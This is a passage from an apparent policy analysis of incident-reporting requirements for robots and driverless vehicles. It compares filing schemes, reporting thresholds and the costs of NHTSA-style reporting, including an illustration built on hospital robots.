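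Companies could also file a short notice at once, saying for example that a robot had ignored a stop command, and explain why later. This suits urgent events but requires two filings for each. NHTSA expects companies to update only 9 percent of their initial driver-assistance reports and 4 percent of their five-day reports on driverless cars, which suggests that a single, slightly later report is often enough.

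Periodic totals save the most work for common events such as protective stops, where one number can replace thousands of forms. They omit the details of each event, so an investigator cannot tell whether ten failures happened in the same corridor or after the same update. A company could keep those details and provide them on request. The California DMV took a similar approach when it dropped a plan to make operators of heavy driverless trucks list every route and local road they would use. Companies had objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain as they grew, so the department relied instead on regular operating data and its power to ask about particular incidents. NHTSA also declined to collect mileage from every company because it can request the figures during an investigation, but this means outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from its data alone.

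Size thresholds help small companies, which fixed costs hurt most, but a small company can still operate a dangerous machine. CISA's proposal would exempt many small businesses but still cover some organizations in important sectors, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and small rural "critical access" hospitals.

For robots, it might be better to place most of the reporting duty on the manufacturer, which can spread the fixed costs over every robot it sells. A small hospital would only have to save the log and pass it on. Exempting small hospitals could hide a fault that appeared once in each of forty of them. Severity thresholds can also hide repeated faults. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act which found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

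### What would reporting have to prevent?

Governments rarely estimate the benefits of reporting in dollars, even when they give precise estimates of its costs. NHTSA believes that finding defects sooner outweighs the burden on small businesses, and notes that reports on driver-assistance systems have informed many investigations. It does not estimate how many crashes the reporting has prevented. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains, fairly, that nobody has tried to assess whether the safety benefit is proportionate to the burden.

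A company may undervalue reporting because a prevented accident leaves no record and because the benefits often go to someone other than the company that pays. If one manufacturer's report leads a second to check its stop buttons, the first has paid to make the second's customers safer. This is a good reason not to leave reporting entirely to each company's own weighing of costs and benefits.

The order would cover its estimated costs if it prevented one death every four years. NHTSA's analysts spend an estimated 6,582 hours a year reading crash reports, at a cost of about $708,000. Together with the companies' $2.4 million, that makes $3.1 million a year. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses regulations, which exceeds four years of these costs. The order would have to prevent more harm than this to cover its full cost, because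 the total leaves out sorting, lawsuits, and the investigations and recalls that may follow.

For the 200 hospital robots, filing and reading the 37 reports would cost about $12,000 a year. If a broken hip costs $40,000 to treat, preventing one every three years would cover that cost. But if the company also had to spend $50,000 a year on logs, training and procedures that it would not otherwise need, the reports would have to prevent about three broken hips every two years.
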